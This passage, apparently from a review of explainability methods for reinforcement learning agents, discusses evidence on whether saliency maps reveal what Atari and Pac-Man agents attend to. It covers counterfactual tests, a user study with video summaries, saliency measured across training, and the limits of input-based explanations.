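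In Amidar, the maps highlighted the displayed score about as strongly as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues changed the score in four ways, for instance by resetting it to 0 at intervals or making it count down from 3,000. The agent's rewards fell by different amounts, often because it died early, but the maps hardly changed. The four correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one was statistically significant.

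Atrey and colleagues rightly conclude that the maps do not determine how the agent will behave, but the same test also supports the map in one respect. The map suggested that the agent used the displayed score, and changing the score did affect its play. The map couldn't show how the agent used the score.

The third test concerned Amidar's enemies, which seemed more salient when they were close to the player. The 1,000 recorded frames showed no consistent relation between distance and saliency. Moving the enemies by hand didn't reveal one either, with correlations between −0.063 and 0.039. People had seen a pattern across frames that wasn't there, although the map had not misled them about any single frame.

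Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and then testing these by experiment. Hypotheses drawn from a responsibility score for pixels would need the same testing, because the score also doesn't show whether the network represents a group of pixels as a tunnel or an enemy.

### Whether saliency maps help people understand an agent

*Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021), the largest user study covered here, combined saliency maps with short video summaries of Pac-Man agents. It divided 133 people, recruited online, into four groups. Two groups saw clips chosen at random from the agent's play. The other two saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which selects varied moments with large value gaps. One group in each pair also saw saliency maps overlaid in green on the video.

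The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which doesn't use blurring. It starts from the Q-value of the chosen action and works backwards through the network, dividing each neuron's value among the neurons that fed into it until it reaches the pixels. The values in each layer add up to the same total.

The three agents had different rewards. One received the usual points, one was rewarded only for power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. Participants picked the objects that mattered most to each agent and described its strategy. They also compared the agents in pairs and chose the better player in each pair.

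| Clips | Saliency maps | Average score for picking objects | Correct comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

Better clips helped people pick the right objects, both without maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p = 0.00003). The maps made no significant improvement in either task. With random clips, they may have made it harder to pick the right objects, though the statistical test could detect only improvements. The maps came closest to a significant improvement in the comparisons with random clips (p = 0.06) and the descriptions of strategy with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips (p = 0.09).

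Many participants seem to have made little use of the maps. On average, fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their object choices mentioned the green areas. Some pilot participants thought an agent with widely spread attention was good because it considered more information, when it hadn't yet learned what to look at. The maps also changed constantly as the video played. A still picture with a few labelled objects might have worked better, so the study is stronger evidence against moving heat maps than against feature-based explanations in general.

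Participants with AI experience did better at comparing agents when they saw maps, but each group had only four or five of them. Earlier agent studies that Huber and colleagues cite also found at most weak benefits.

### Measuring saliency throughout training

More recently, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured saliency numerically instead of inspecting maps by eye. They add up the saliency of all the pixels that belong to an object, such as the paddle or the ball, and average the totals over a fixed set of screens. They repeat this at many points during training. Because the screens stay the same, any change in the averages must come from the network. This addresses the worry that a map may mostly reflect large objects or sharp edges.

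Beylier and colleagues compared four learning algorithms on Atari games, several reward functions in a version of Pong, and simulated people who use both sight and a sense of body position. They repeated their main results with several kinds of saliency map. They also measured behaviour separately, for instance by changing the colours of the bricks in Breakout to see which agents coped. They report that differences in saliency corresponded to differences in behaviour, and that they could use the totals to identify agents that relied too heavily on a redundant sense.

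This answers much of Atrey and colleagues' criticism, because Beylier and colleagues do not treat the totals alone as evidence that a policy uses an object. But adding up pixel scores doesn't help if the scores miss back-up causes. If a blurring map gives 0 to both the light and the pedestrian, their totals are 0 too. This is likely to happen with redundant senses, since each can stand in for the other.

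### Inputs do not explain long-term goals

Baier, Keane and colleagues object in their 2026 overview, *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, that highlighting the features behind an action does not show how the action serves the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to deal with its consequences. The method was designed for single decisions, such as labelling a photograph, where there is nothing further to explain.

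Even a perfect map of the chess position would mark only the bishop, the knight that protects it and the two trapped pieces, not the moves by which White goes on to win one of them. The players who benefited from SARFA knew chess well enough to work out those moves. Someone who had just learned the rules might see the four bright squares and still not understand the move being explained.

Degrees of responsibility share this limitation. If the light and the pedestrian each have a degree of 1/2, a passenger learns that the car had two reasons to brake and would still have braked if either one were removed. A saliency map that scored both at 0 would have suggested that neither mattered. But both explanations leave out the collision the car avoided. SVERL's outcome values come closer, since they measure how much knowing a feature raises or lowers the expected return, but they don't show the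 events that lead to that effect.
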